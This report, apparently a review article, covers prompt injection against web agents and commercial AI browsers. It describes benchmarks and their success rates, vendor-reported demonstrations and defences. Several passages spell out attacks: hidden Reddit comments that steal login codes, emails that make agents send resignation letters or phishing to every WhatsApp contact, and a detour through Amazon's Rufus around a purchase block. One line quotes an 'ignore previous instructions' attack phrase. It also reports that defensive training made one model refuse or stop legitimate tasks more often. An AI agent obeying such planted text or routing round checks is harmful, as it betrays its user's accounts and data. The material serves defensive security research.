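Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zscaler names the signature its product uses to detect the pages, and Unit 42 lists several Palo Alto Networks products for customers. Sewani says that Forcepoint blocks the addresses he found. In September 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum, Proofpoint introduced features that scan emails for attacks on AI agents, well before it published its findings from the criminal forums.

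This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the companies' descriptions of the pages. It gives little reason to doubt that the pages existed, since other researchers could open them and in two cases another company had found the same site. Zscaler says its sandbox results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", and Sewani calls a page containing a request for a poem about corn a sophisticated denial-of-service attack. The same companies sometimes publish facts that weaken their case, such as Zscaler's observation about the wallet and Unit 42's statement that it knows of no successful attack on an ad-checking system. These deserve more weight because they don't help the companies sell anything.

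## Experiments that measure how often agents are hijacked

In a laboratory, researchers can trace a planted instruction from the page to its result, because they control the website, write the user's request and inspect what the agent did. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Agents differ, but much of the spread arises because studies define success differently.

### Building a test

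A controlled test needs a copied or simulated website, a user's task, a planted instruction and a check on the outcome. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) combines these in a benchmark that later studies have reused. It runs on closed servers, with working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and of a Reddit-style forum, so an agent could delete a project without harming anyone.

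The user's tasks were simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue or commenting on a post. The researchers wrote 21 goals for the attacker, including deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the account and posting an insult. The attacker could only add posts or comments, as an ordinary member can, and could not change the page's layout or add a pop-up. Evtimov and colleagues criticise earlier tests for giving the attacker more control than this. Someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor and doesn't need to hijack an agent.

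The planted text was visible and claimed that the user's task required a detour to another page. In the main tests, the attacker knew the user's task. The software sent the agent straight to the page containing the text, so the results don't measure how likely an agent is to reach such a page on its own. The experiment tested each attacker goal with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the instruction, for 84 test cases in total.

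*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* uses a similar design on its six copied services and records the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots at each step. Attack success differed very little across three page representations, whether they were used alone or combined. That makes sense for visible instructions, which appear in every representation.

### Starting, completing and still doing the user's task

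Evtimov and colleagues scored each run in three ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's task. A program examined the website to see whether the attacker had succeeded, for example whether private data had reached the attacker's server. Another program checked whether the agent had finished the user's task. Without this last check, an agent that stopped working immediately would get a perfect security score.

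The table gives some of the results.

| Model and setup | Started to follow the instruction | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its standing instructions | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, standing instructions labelled "developer" | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |
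| OpenAI o1, standing instructions labelled "system" | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The two o1 setups differ only in the label on the text that tells the model what it can do. Changing the label moved the first measure by 27 percentage points but the second by only one case, from 13 to 14 out of 84. One setup looks much safer on the first measure alone, even though the attacker would have done almost equally well against either.

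In the last row, the agent started to follow the instruction in 72 of the 84 cases and finished the user's task in 59, so it must have done both in at least 47. An agent can therefore be diverted and still finish the user's task, which gives the user less reason to look for a problem.

Few agents completed the attacker's goal, which Evtimov and colleagues attribute to "security through incompetence". In nearly half of one set of GPT-4o runs that they reviewed by hand, the agent's first action after reading the attacker's text served the attacker. Some of those agents later returned to the user's task, and others got lost and clicked on unrelated parts of the page. Even with no attack, the o1 agent completed only 21% of standard tasks, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 2%. If incompetence was the main protection, more capable agents would complete the attacker's goal more often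 unless they also became harder to divert.

### Where "up to 86%" comes from

Coverage of *AI Agent Traps* repeats the claim that hidden instructions take over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, a figure rounded from the 85.7% in the table above.

Franklin and colleagues at DeepMind cite WASP for the finding that simple injections "partially commandeer" agents in up to 86% of scenarios, and add that agents complete the attacker's goal far less often. This is accurate, but it appears in a passage about text hidden in a page's code, whereas WASP put its instructions in visible posts and issues. A summary of their paper on the DAIR.AI Academy website presents the 86% as their own finding about hidden HTML. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) does cite WASP, but it gives 16% to 86% simply as attack success rates and omits the rates at which agents completed the attacker's goal, which ranged from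 0% to 17%.

The result covers only one setup of the o1 model and a visible instruction written by someone who knew the user's task. The model began to follow the instruction in 72 of 84 tests and did what the attacker wanted in 14. In the same passage, Franklin and colleagues cite a more suitable experiment for hidden text, in which Verma and Yadav (2025) placed instructions in the HTML of 280 pages. The instructions changed between 15% and 29% of the summaries, depending on the model.

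### Searching for attacks automatically

WASP used a few fixed templates, but a determined attacker would work out why an attempt failed and try again. Syros and colleagues automated that process in their system, MUZZLE.

MUZZLE first runs the target agent on an ordinary task and records what reaches the model. It ranks the places on the pages the agent visited where an outsider could write and the agent is likely to look. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request, to record the steps involved. A language model then drafts an instruction to suit that context, and MUZZLE plants it and runs the agent on the complete task. MUZZLE rewrites the text if the agent read it but ignored it, and tries another place if the agent never saw it. One successful search took about 15 minutes, so an attacker could run many.

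Syros and colleagues tested agents on copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-adverts site and a database tool. They used three models and two agent frameworks, and ran each combination of agent and goal five times. In the 100 runs they reported, the agents adopted the attacker's goal in 71 and completed it in 44. Several of the 44 successful runs pursued the same goal on the same site, although the researchers describe them as 44 distinct attacks.

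The choice of model affected how far a hijacked agent went. On the forum, with the same three goals, the results were as follows.

| Model | Runs | Adopted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal most often but tended to return to the user's task before doing something irreversible, such as deleting an account. The other two models completed the attacker's task every time they started it. If the test had recorded only the first step, GPT-4o would have ranked as the least safe of the three.

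The framework also affected how often attacks succeeded. In Agent-E, one component plans the task and another operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that an attacker has taken over the browsing component. On the code-hosting site, Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for Browser Use, which plans and acts in a single loop. Browser Use never installed an eavesdropping connection on the user's project, apparently because the form was too long for it to complete.

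In two tests, the attack crossed from one site to another. In one, the user asked only about an item for sale, but text on the classified-adverts site sent the agent to the database tool, where it logged in with stored credentials and deleted a table. The attack succeeded in two of five runs.

Syros and colleagues also compared their attacks with WASP's fixed template. Over 30 runs, MUZZLE's instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 86.7% and WASP's in 20%. The 86.7% counts completed goals, unlike WASP's 86%, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. It also favours MUZZLE, because the researchers chose goals for which they had already confirmed a working attack. It therefore measures how reliably a proven attack works again. A new search succeeds less often, as the result of 44 out of 100 shows.

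### Hijacking an agent in the middle of a task

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to make the agent carry out the attacker's goal and then return to the user's task. The attack places up to three pieces of text along a route through the site. The first only points the agent towards a certain page. Later ones present the attacker's goal as a step the task requires, and tell the agent to continue with the task afterwards. The attacker knows the layout of the public part of the site but not the user's exact request.

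The researchers extended WASP's sites so that the agent had to navigate a short, medium or long route. They also reduced the number of operations that the attacker's goal required, to avoid counting an agent as secure when it merely lacked the skill to finish. This change makes their completion rates higher than WASP's original ones regardless of the attack, so the fair comparison is with WASP's template on the same extended sites. The table gives single-attempt results for GitLab, with 24 cases per route and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the model.

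| Route | Attacker's goal, WebTrap | Attacker's goal, WASP template | User's task, WebTrap | User's task, WASP template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 58.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Short | 50.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 100% |

On the long route, WebTrap completed the attacker's goal in only two more cases than the template, but it left far more of the user's tasks intact. On the medium route, it completed the attacker's goal in many more cases than the template but did more damage to the user's tasks. The claim that the attack leaves the user's work undisturbed therefore holds only on some routes.

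Liu and colleagues also recorded whether each run achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both, since separate success rates don't show how often the two occur together. On long routes across both sites, the agent completed both goals in 60 of 126 runs, only the attacker's in 12, only the user's in 42 and neither in 12. The best of the older attacks achieved both goals in 22 runs. In the 60 runs, the user would have received a finished task, although a log of the agent's actions would still show the detour.

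Attacks generally worked better on longer routes, which the researchers link to what they call action inertia. In a related test with folders and files, as the model went deeper, it became more likely to continue in the same direction and worse at judging whether a correct path was correct. An agent that takes one step for an attacker may therefore be more likely to take the next.

### A login prompt that suits any task

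LoginTrap's false login prompts don't depend on the user's task. To test them, Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages and added login pop-ups, each giving a reason to log in that matched the page's subject. A language model drafted the reasons, and the researchers kept a draft once two test models had both chosen to log in. They then ran 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as comparing products or looking up information, with four models in the Browser Use framework: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

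On average, the agents clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered personal details in 86%. The researchers had put these invented details in the agent's background information, and an agent without them would have had less to reveal. Each agent could take at most five steps, and these rates don't show whether it finished the user's task.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent in filling in the form after the click. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. As in the forum tests with GPT-4.1, an agent that was good at completing tasks was also good at completing the attacker's. The framework again made a difference, with the share of tasks in which GPT-4o entered details ranging from 68% to 89% across three frameworks.

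LoginTrap's high rates are less surprising because its requests are closer to ordinary phishing than WASP's are. Legitimate websites often interrupt visitors with login prompts, but few ask them to delete a project before posting a comment.

### From the first step to the attacker's goal

Dividing the completed attacks by those that started gives a rough measure of how often a diverted agent went all the way.

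| Study and setup | Started | Completed | Completed, as a share of started |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, o1 with the "system" label | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| MUZZLE, all runs | 71% | 44% | 62% |
| WebTrap, long GitLab route | 95.8% | 66.7% | 70% |
| LoginTrap, average of four models | 93% | 86% | 92% |

Differences in the attacker's goals may explain some of the steep rise between 2025 and 2026 in the last column. Filling in a login form takes fewer steps than creating an access key and sending it to a stranger, and WebTrap deliberately simplified the attacker's goals. MUZZLE's forum tests are better evidence because only the model changed, while the site and goals stayed the same. They suggest that some models follow through on the attacker's goals much more reliably than others, but 15 runs per model are too few to establish by how much.

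### What counts as one attempt

A success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. In WASP, an attempt is one agent's encounter with one fixed piece of text. In MUZZLE, it is a whole search, in which the attacker may fail several times before the result is counted. Liu and colleagues report results for both a single try and the best of three. On the long GitLab route, attackers achieved their goal in 66.7% of cases with one try and 91.7% with three. In a test with files, the rate rose from 25% to 55%.

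Guo and colleagues also counted the pages on which the attack worked at least once in nine attempts. With Browser Use, this was every page for every model. This result adds little to the 86% figure, because a page on which the attack worked only 40% of the time would have a 99% chance of at least one success in nine independent attempts.

AI developers publish injection rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Evtimov and colleagues objected in 2025 that the tests behind these rates were often not public, so outsiders could not repeat them or compare results across developers. A rate of 1% could mean that one attempt in 100 worked, or that an attacker with 100 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 1% of the scenarios. The second result would indicate a much safer agent. Readers can't tell which is meant unless the developer states whether the rate counts attempts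 or scenarios, what the attacker's goal was, and whether the attacker could rewrite the text after each failure.

### Repeated exposure

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
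|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a defense cuts the success rate to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. This helps considerably when attempts are limited or take a lot of effort, but only a little when software can make them with little effort.

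However, attempts are seldom independent. Suppose 1% of planted texts always work on a certain model and the other 99% never do. An agent that meets 100 different texts has a 63% chance of falling for at least one, but an agent that meets the same text 100 times has only a 1% chance, because every attempt has the same result. If 100 users each run an agent on this model, one agent is hijacked on average, whether the agents all meet the same text or each meets a different one. But if they all meet the same text, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are hijacked at once.

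Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. MUZZLE adapts after each failure, so its later attempts should be stronger than its first. WebTrap's early texts prepare the agent for the later ones. Defenders can also remove the text or update the model, which may stop a previously successful attack from working altogether.

If WebTrap's three tries had been independent, its single-try success rates of 66.7% and 25% would have risen to 96.3% and 57.8% after three tries. The observed rates were 91.7% and 55%. Both are slightly lower, as one would expect if some cases are harder than others, but each difference amounts to about one test case, which is too little to show whether the tries were independent.

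Each planted instruction the agent reads counts as one attempt in the formula. Few pages contain one, so an agent faces far fewer attempts than the number of pages it opens. The 63% figure is more relevant to an attacker who posts repeatedly on a site where a particular agent works every day, or to a company that runs thousands of agents.

### Why laboratory rates exceed compliance on real pages

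Khodayari and colleagues gave models instructions from live web pages as plain text, and the models followed 3.9% of them. Several differences between the studies raise the laboratory rates.

Wording is probably the largest factor. MUZZLE and WASP's template were tested with the same goals against the same kind of agent, and the completion rate rose from 20% with WASP's template to 86.7% with MUZZLE's better-worded and better-placed text. The gap is wide even allowing for the favourable choice of goals. A typical instruction on a live page, such as a request for random numbers, is unrelated to what the user wants, whereas the laboratory attacks present the attacker's goal as part of the user's task.

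Verma and Yadav's experiment is closer to the test on live text because it also used summaries. Instructions written by the researchers changed 15% to 29% of the summaries. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and a summary can change without the agent obeying the instruction. Still, it suggests that text written for an experiment works several times better than live text, even when the agent only has to summarise.

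Laboratory tests also make sure that the agent sees the text. When MUZZLE published new posts on its busy forum, other posts buried them and the agent never read them, so the system switched to replies under existing posts. LoginTrap's agents started on the attacker's page, so its success rate leaves out attempts that fail to bring an agent to the page.

The licence scam Zscaler reported, a real page written to make money, got 4 of 26 models to pay, a rate between the two extremes. The rates also depend on which agents were tested. The models named in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models could resist injected instructions more often or carry them out more reliably, so the rates may not apply to them. Syros and colleagues add that none of the agents they attacked had dedicated defences against injection, so their results may overstate the risk for a product that has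 them.

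## Demonstrations against AI browsers on the market

Commercial AI browsers have defences that the agents in most experiments lack, and since the summer of 2025 several research teams have tried to get past these defences. Most teams describe an attack that worked and the vendor's response, but don't give a success rate.

### A Reddit comment and a login code

In July 2025 the browser company Brave, which was building its own AI agent, examined Perplexity's Comet for comparison. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that started with a Reddit comment hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it.

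In the demonstration, a user opened the Reddit post and pressed Comet's summarise button. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the instructions in the comment. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a login code to that address, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then replied to the comment with the address and the code, which the attacker could use to take over the Perplexity account.

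Comet needed only the sessions the user had left open. Because it could read the user's mailbox, it could pass a login check that relies on an emailed code.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete when it retested on 28 July. Another test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and that Brave had reported the problem again. Brave competes with Perplexity and had a reason to publicise the flaw, but it also reported the test that favoured Perplexity.

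Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the weakness affected more than one company. He also says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, including asking the user before any sensitive action and keeping agent mode separate from ordinary browsing.

### OpenAI attacks its own browser

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025. By 23 October, several people had posted examples of successful injections on social media, according to Fortune (2025). One used buttons that secretly copied text to the user's clipboard. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to two safeguards: a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent operates on a sensitive site.

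OpenAI also searched for attacks itself, using a model it had trained for the purpose. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes one attack the model found. The attacker sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read that email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

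Other attacks that OpenAI found led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In WASP, agents often got lost before completing the attacker's goal. Such incompetence seems to have protected Atlas much less.

In the same post, OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. The company says it aims to find new attacks before criminals do and to make them harder and more expensive to carry out. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

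### Seven browsers and the barrier between sites

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) reported working attacks on AI browsers, including data theft. The security company didn't name the products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree how and when to publish a flaw. Without the names, other researchers can't check whether the attacks still work.

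*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) names the seven products it covers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them by hand in late January and early February and presented the results in April. They wanted to know whether a browser would still keep websites apart, as the same-origin policy requires, if an injection succeeded, so they checked what each agent could read and do. They then tried one simple injection, in which the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed.

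| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed into a page when the page instructed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
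| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

The researchers carried out a complete data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, an embedded site stole content from the page around it. This is the more worrying version because adverts often appear inside pages that contain private information. In the other, a page stole content from a site embedded in it, which is harder to use in practice because sites with private data often refuse to load inside another site's frame or don't recognise the user there.

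OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection, although the paper calls the Atlas attack a full proof of concept. Both descriptions could be accurate if the user's request gave the page some of its authority, help that an attacker would not have.

Claude for Chrome, Gemini and Comet had the access needed for such a theft but refused the simple injection. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside pages, which the researchers used to forge an action on another site, though without a working injection. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password displayed as dots.

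Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes used information from one site in later answers about another, which is a risk even without an injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent could recognise a fake bank page as phishing but later give out the page's phone number as the bank's own.

The least risky products were also the least capable. The agent in Firefox received text from a page only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. Edge was the exception among the restricted products, since its agent could read tabs from several sites without asking the user. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped to fund the study.

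Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and Perplexity declined the report, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. In their paper, they recommend that users avoid AI browsers for now.

### Old tricks that work on agents

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (May 2026) argues that research on these products has focused too narrowly on prompt injection. Agents may also mistake tricks used on people for steps in a task, as they did with LoginTrap's false login prompts. The paper lists 20 attacks, some traditional and some specific to language models, of which the researchers implemented 18. Ten traditional web threats reappeared, often in stronger form.

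The researchers also tried 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors and report that the attacks worked across them. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one model, though browsers built on these models may not all be equally exposed, because each product adds its own permissions and checks.

### A puzzle that ended with stolen credentials

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that presented the theft of login credentials as part of a game. It worked on five AI browsers and on Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user opened a web page containing a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. In the last step, the agent went to the user's work account on GitHub, copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker. None of the six agents identified this as a breach of its rules.

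In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) points out that the credentials were in a harmless file LayerX had created for the test. But the agents had real access to a logged-in account, and LayerX warns that an attacker could send them to any other site where the user was logged in.

The table gives the vendors' responses as LayerX recorded them.

| Product | Reported to the vendor | Result |
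|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Report closed without action |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX published five to eight months after these reports. It does not say when OpenAI fixed Atlas or how many attempts the attack took on each product.

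LayerX claims that an attacker can use this method to make an AI browser carry out any command. Its test supports only the narrower claim that one page got six agents to hand over one kind of secret. The attack also requires a user to ask an agent to solve puzzles on a stranger's website, which few people do, whereas the Comet attack needed only a request for a summary.

### Messages to every WhatsApp contact

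The security company Zenity carried out the broadest set of demonstrations. In March 2026, it showed that attackers could use Comet to steal files from a user's computer and take over a password vault, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). On 5 August, it presented a larger study at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports a total of more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

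The results of the attacks ranged from stolen data to control of the user's device, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker made, though the victim must still give the agent a task that exposes it to the attacker's text. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) says this text could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post.

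Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser. In the first, a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. The researchers had planted a comment under the post that sent the agent to a website they controlled. Atlas followed the instructions there and opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in. It then read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. Atlas displayed its red marking for a sensitive site while the messages went out.

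The attack sent ordinary messages from the account holder's own WhatsApp session, without breaking WhatsApp's encryption or exploiting a flaw in the service. According to Gulf News, the message invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could have spread through any contact who asked a similar agent to sign them up.

### An Amazon order that Atlas could not place

The second attack also began with a comment on X and a harmless request. Atlas opened Amazon, put a tablet in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers tried for a couple of days to make it continue but failed.

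They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order, although it described the tablet as an Xbox. The researchers hadn't tampered with Rufus, which had received a normal request from a logged-in customer.

OpenAI's safeguard covered one button, but Amazon offered another way to place the same order. OpenAI can't easily anticipate every such route, because any shop may add an assistant that accepts orders in ordinary language. Amazon had little reason to treat the request as suspicious. Stopping this attack would have required Atlas to recognise the message to Rufus as a purchase, or Amazon to ask for confirmation that an agent couldn't give.

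Zenity attributes the refusal at the button to a fixed rule in Atlas's code, whereas the other safeguards relied on a model's judgement. In the abstract for its conference talk, Zenity says that limits enforced in code beat model training "every time". The refusal supports that view, but the user would still have paid for the tablet.

### From one email to several accounts

Zenity attacked Claude for Chrome through an email containing invisible instructions. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that when the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, including this one, the agent ended up running the attacker's code in the user's logged-in session. The code copied the contents of the Gmail inbox to the attacker's server and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker.

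The researchers also took over accounts on Slack and X. They started a login or a password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the verification code and passed it on. Brave had used the same weakness in its attack on Comet. An agent with access to a user's email can often get into accounts the user never opened in the browser, because many services send login codes and reset links by email.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that Claude for Chrome could run code inside web pages, but they had no injection that would make it do so for an attacker. Zenity developed one and reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, around the time of the university's tests.

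### What a successful attack can establish

One successful demonstration proves that, on the day of the test, a stranger's text could reach a user's account through a product people could install. It also disproves any claim that the product's safeguards stop every attack. The earlier experiments on copied websites could not show this about a commercial browser.

A video demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works, because an attack that works once in 50 attempts looks the same on video as one that works every time. Zenity redesigned its pages several times and published the version that succeeded.

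A demonstration does not show that the attack still works, since vendors change their products with little notice. During the university study, Google gave Gemini the ability to type into web pages, which it had lacked in the researchers' earlier tests. Brave's record for Comet includes a fix that failed, another that seemed to work, and a later finding that the problem remained.

Comparisons between products are especially unreliable. The simple injection in the university study worked on Atlas but failed on Claude for Chrome, Gemini and Comet. Yet Zenity, which later demonstrated attacks on all four, judged Atlas the best protected of the products it tested. A plain page of instructions was enough to control Comet, but Atlas refused to continue when Zenity tried the same approach. Zenity's comparison is more informative because its researchers worked much harder on their attacks, but it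 is their impression, not a measured rate.

Counting published attacks doesn't help much in comparing browsers' security either. Atlas appears in most of these studies partly because it was a prominent product from a famous company. A small browser may have no published attacks simply because nobody has tested it.

The researchers' interests also differ. Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding the week of its Black Hat talk (Zenity, 2026). The university researchers had no such product to sell, but they reached a similar conclusion about the design of these browsers.

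### Fixes and disputed bugs

Zenity says some vendors quickly patched the issues it reported, while others treated the behaviour as intended. Anthropic classed the reports on Claude for Chrome as "informative", which usually means the vendor sees no need for immediate action. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that both the Claude and Atlas issues remained unpatched.

OpenAI received the Atlas report on 11 January 2026, 20 days after announcing its December update, though Zenity doesn't say which version it attacked. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection in agents. According to Gulf News, it later told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the newer ChatGPT app.

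Zenity, however, says there is no patch, because the weakness lies in the basic design of an agent that reads untrusted pages and acts in the user's accounts. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may have made the attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness. Zenity's timeline lists no retest after the February reply, so it doesn't show whether the two attacks still worked in August. OpenAI closed Atlas four days after the talk.

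The vendors reasonably argue that some of this behaviour isn't a bug, since attackers use the same abilities that users want. But a vendor can block a particular attack even if it can't eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI blocked LayerX's puzzle attack, according to LayerX, whereas Perplexity closed LayerX's report on the same attack without acting.

OpenAI also advises users to give agents narrow instructions, check confirmation requests carefully and use logged-out mode when a task doesn't require an account. Zenity's first victim had given a narrow instruction, to sign up for one newsletter, but this didn't prevent the attack. Logged-out mode would have prevented both Atlas attacks because the agent would have had no WhatsApp or Amazon session to use, but it would also have prevented Atlas from doing any legitimate task in those accounts.

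## Training models to resist and filtering what they read

When OpenAI found new attacks on Atlas, it retrained the model behind the browser. Developers can also clean a page before the model reads it, label the page as untrusted, or run a second program that looks for planted instructions. These defences aim to lower the chance that the model obeys such instructions, but they don't change the agent's permissions, so an attack that succeeds can do as much damage as before.

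### Removing hidden text

A cleaning program works out how each element of a page will look on screen and deletes text that a person couldn't see. On Saxton's page about bin collections, it would have deleted the white text and the block set not to display. The program has to run before the page is converted to plain text, because the conversion removes the styling.

Removing hidden text from pages suits the instructions now on the web, since Khodayari and colleagues classed about seven in eight of the ones they found as invisible to visitors. But websites also hide text for good reasons. An answer on an FAQ page may stay hidden until someone clicks on the question, and screen readers rely on labels that never appear on screen. Removing all hidden text therefore deletes some of the information the user wants, while keeping some of it leaves attackers places to hide instructions.

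The cleaner checks only the appearance of text, so an attacker can avoid it by writing in plain view. The instructions in WASP were ordinary posts and comments, which even a perfect cleaner would have left in place. Purely persuasive text also gets through because it works by its meaning. For example, a fake council page can state in normal type that garden-waste collection is free.

### Marking untrusted text

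Developers can instead leave the text in place and mark it. With Spotlighting, they put special markers around outside material and tell the model to treat it as information. With Prompt Sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the outside material, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. With no defence, five kinds of fixed attack succeeded in 33.3% of trials on average against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Spotlighting lowered the average to 29.1% and Prompt Sandwiching to 17.1%.

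Spotlighting gave almost no protection against ChatInject, an attack that forges the markers that separate speakers. It succeeded in 45.7% of trials with Spotlighting and 46.2% without it. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh its label. If a model judges who is speaking partly by how the text reads, an attacker can imitate a trusted speaker even in text labeled as coming from another source.

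### Ranking instructions by source

Training can make models respect the labels more reliably. In the instruction hierarchy, an approach OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above those from a tool or web page. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

OpenAI built this ranking into gpt-oss-20b, the open model that Ye and colleagues used for their main test. He and colleagues found that fixed attacks still succeeded against it in 47.3% of AgentDojo trials. An attacker allowed to rewrite its text up to 248 times succeeded in 37 of 40 selected cases. These results show that the ranking was far from enough to stop the attacks, but not how much it helped, because the researchers had no version of the model without it for comparison.

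Ranking also fails when an attack arrives as the user's own message, as with the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found. It doesn't help with a false price on a web page either, because the price doesn't conflict with any instruction from the user or the developer.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model in a sandbox, keeps the attacks that work and trains the model to finish the user's task despite them. One method is to have the model copy the actions it took on a clean version of the same material. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task and receives a score. He and colleagues describe a simple version of that score:

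reward = 1 if the agent completes the user's task and does not carry out the attacker's; otherwise 0

The first condition matters because refusal is a poor response to an indirect injection. A model can safely turn down a user who asks for something harmful, but here the user's request is legitimate, and the page with the planted text may also contain the answer.

Training can still make a model stop or refuse when there is no attack. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by imitation on one collection of attacks, the share of attack-free tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning on the same collection left it at 29.9%. They suggest that such models learn to stop or refuse whenever a text contains anything resembling a command, as web pages very often do.

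### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model that reads the page before the agent does and decides whether it contains an injection. Developers like detectors because they can add one without retraining the agent. If the detector flags the page, the software usually withholds it from the agent.

A detector's performance varies with the wording of the attack. In the AgentDojo tests with Qwen3-4B, a detector called PromptGuard stopped every attack that openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but attacks that used knowledge of the agent's tools still succeeded 31.2% of the time.

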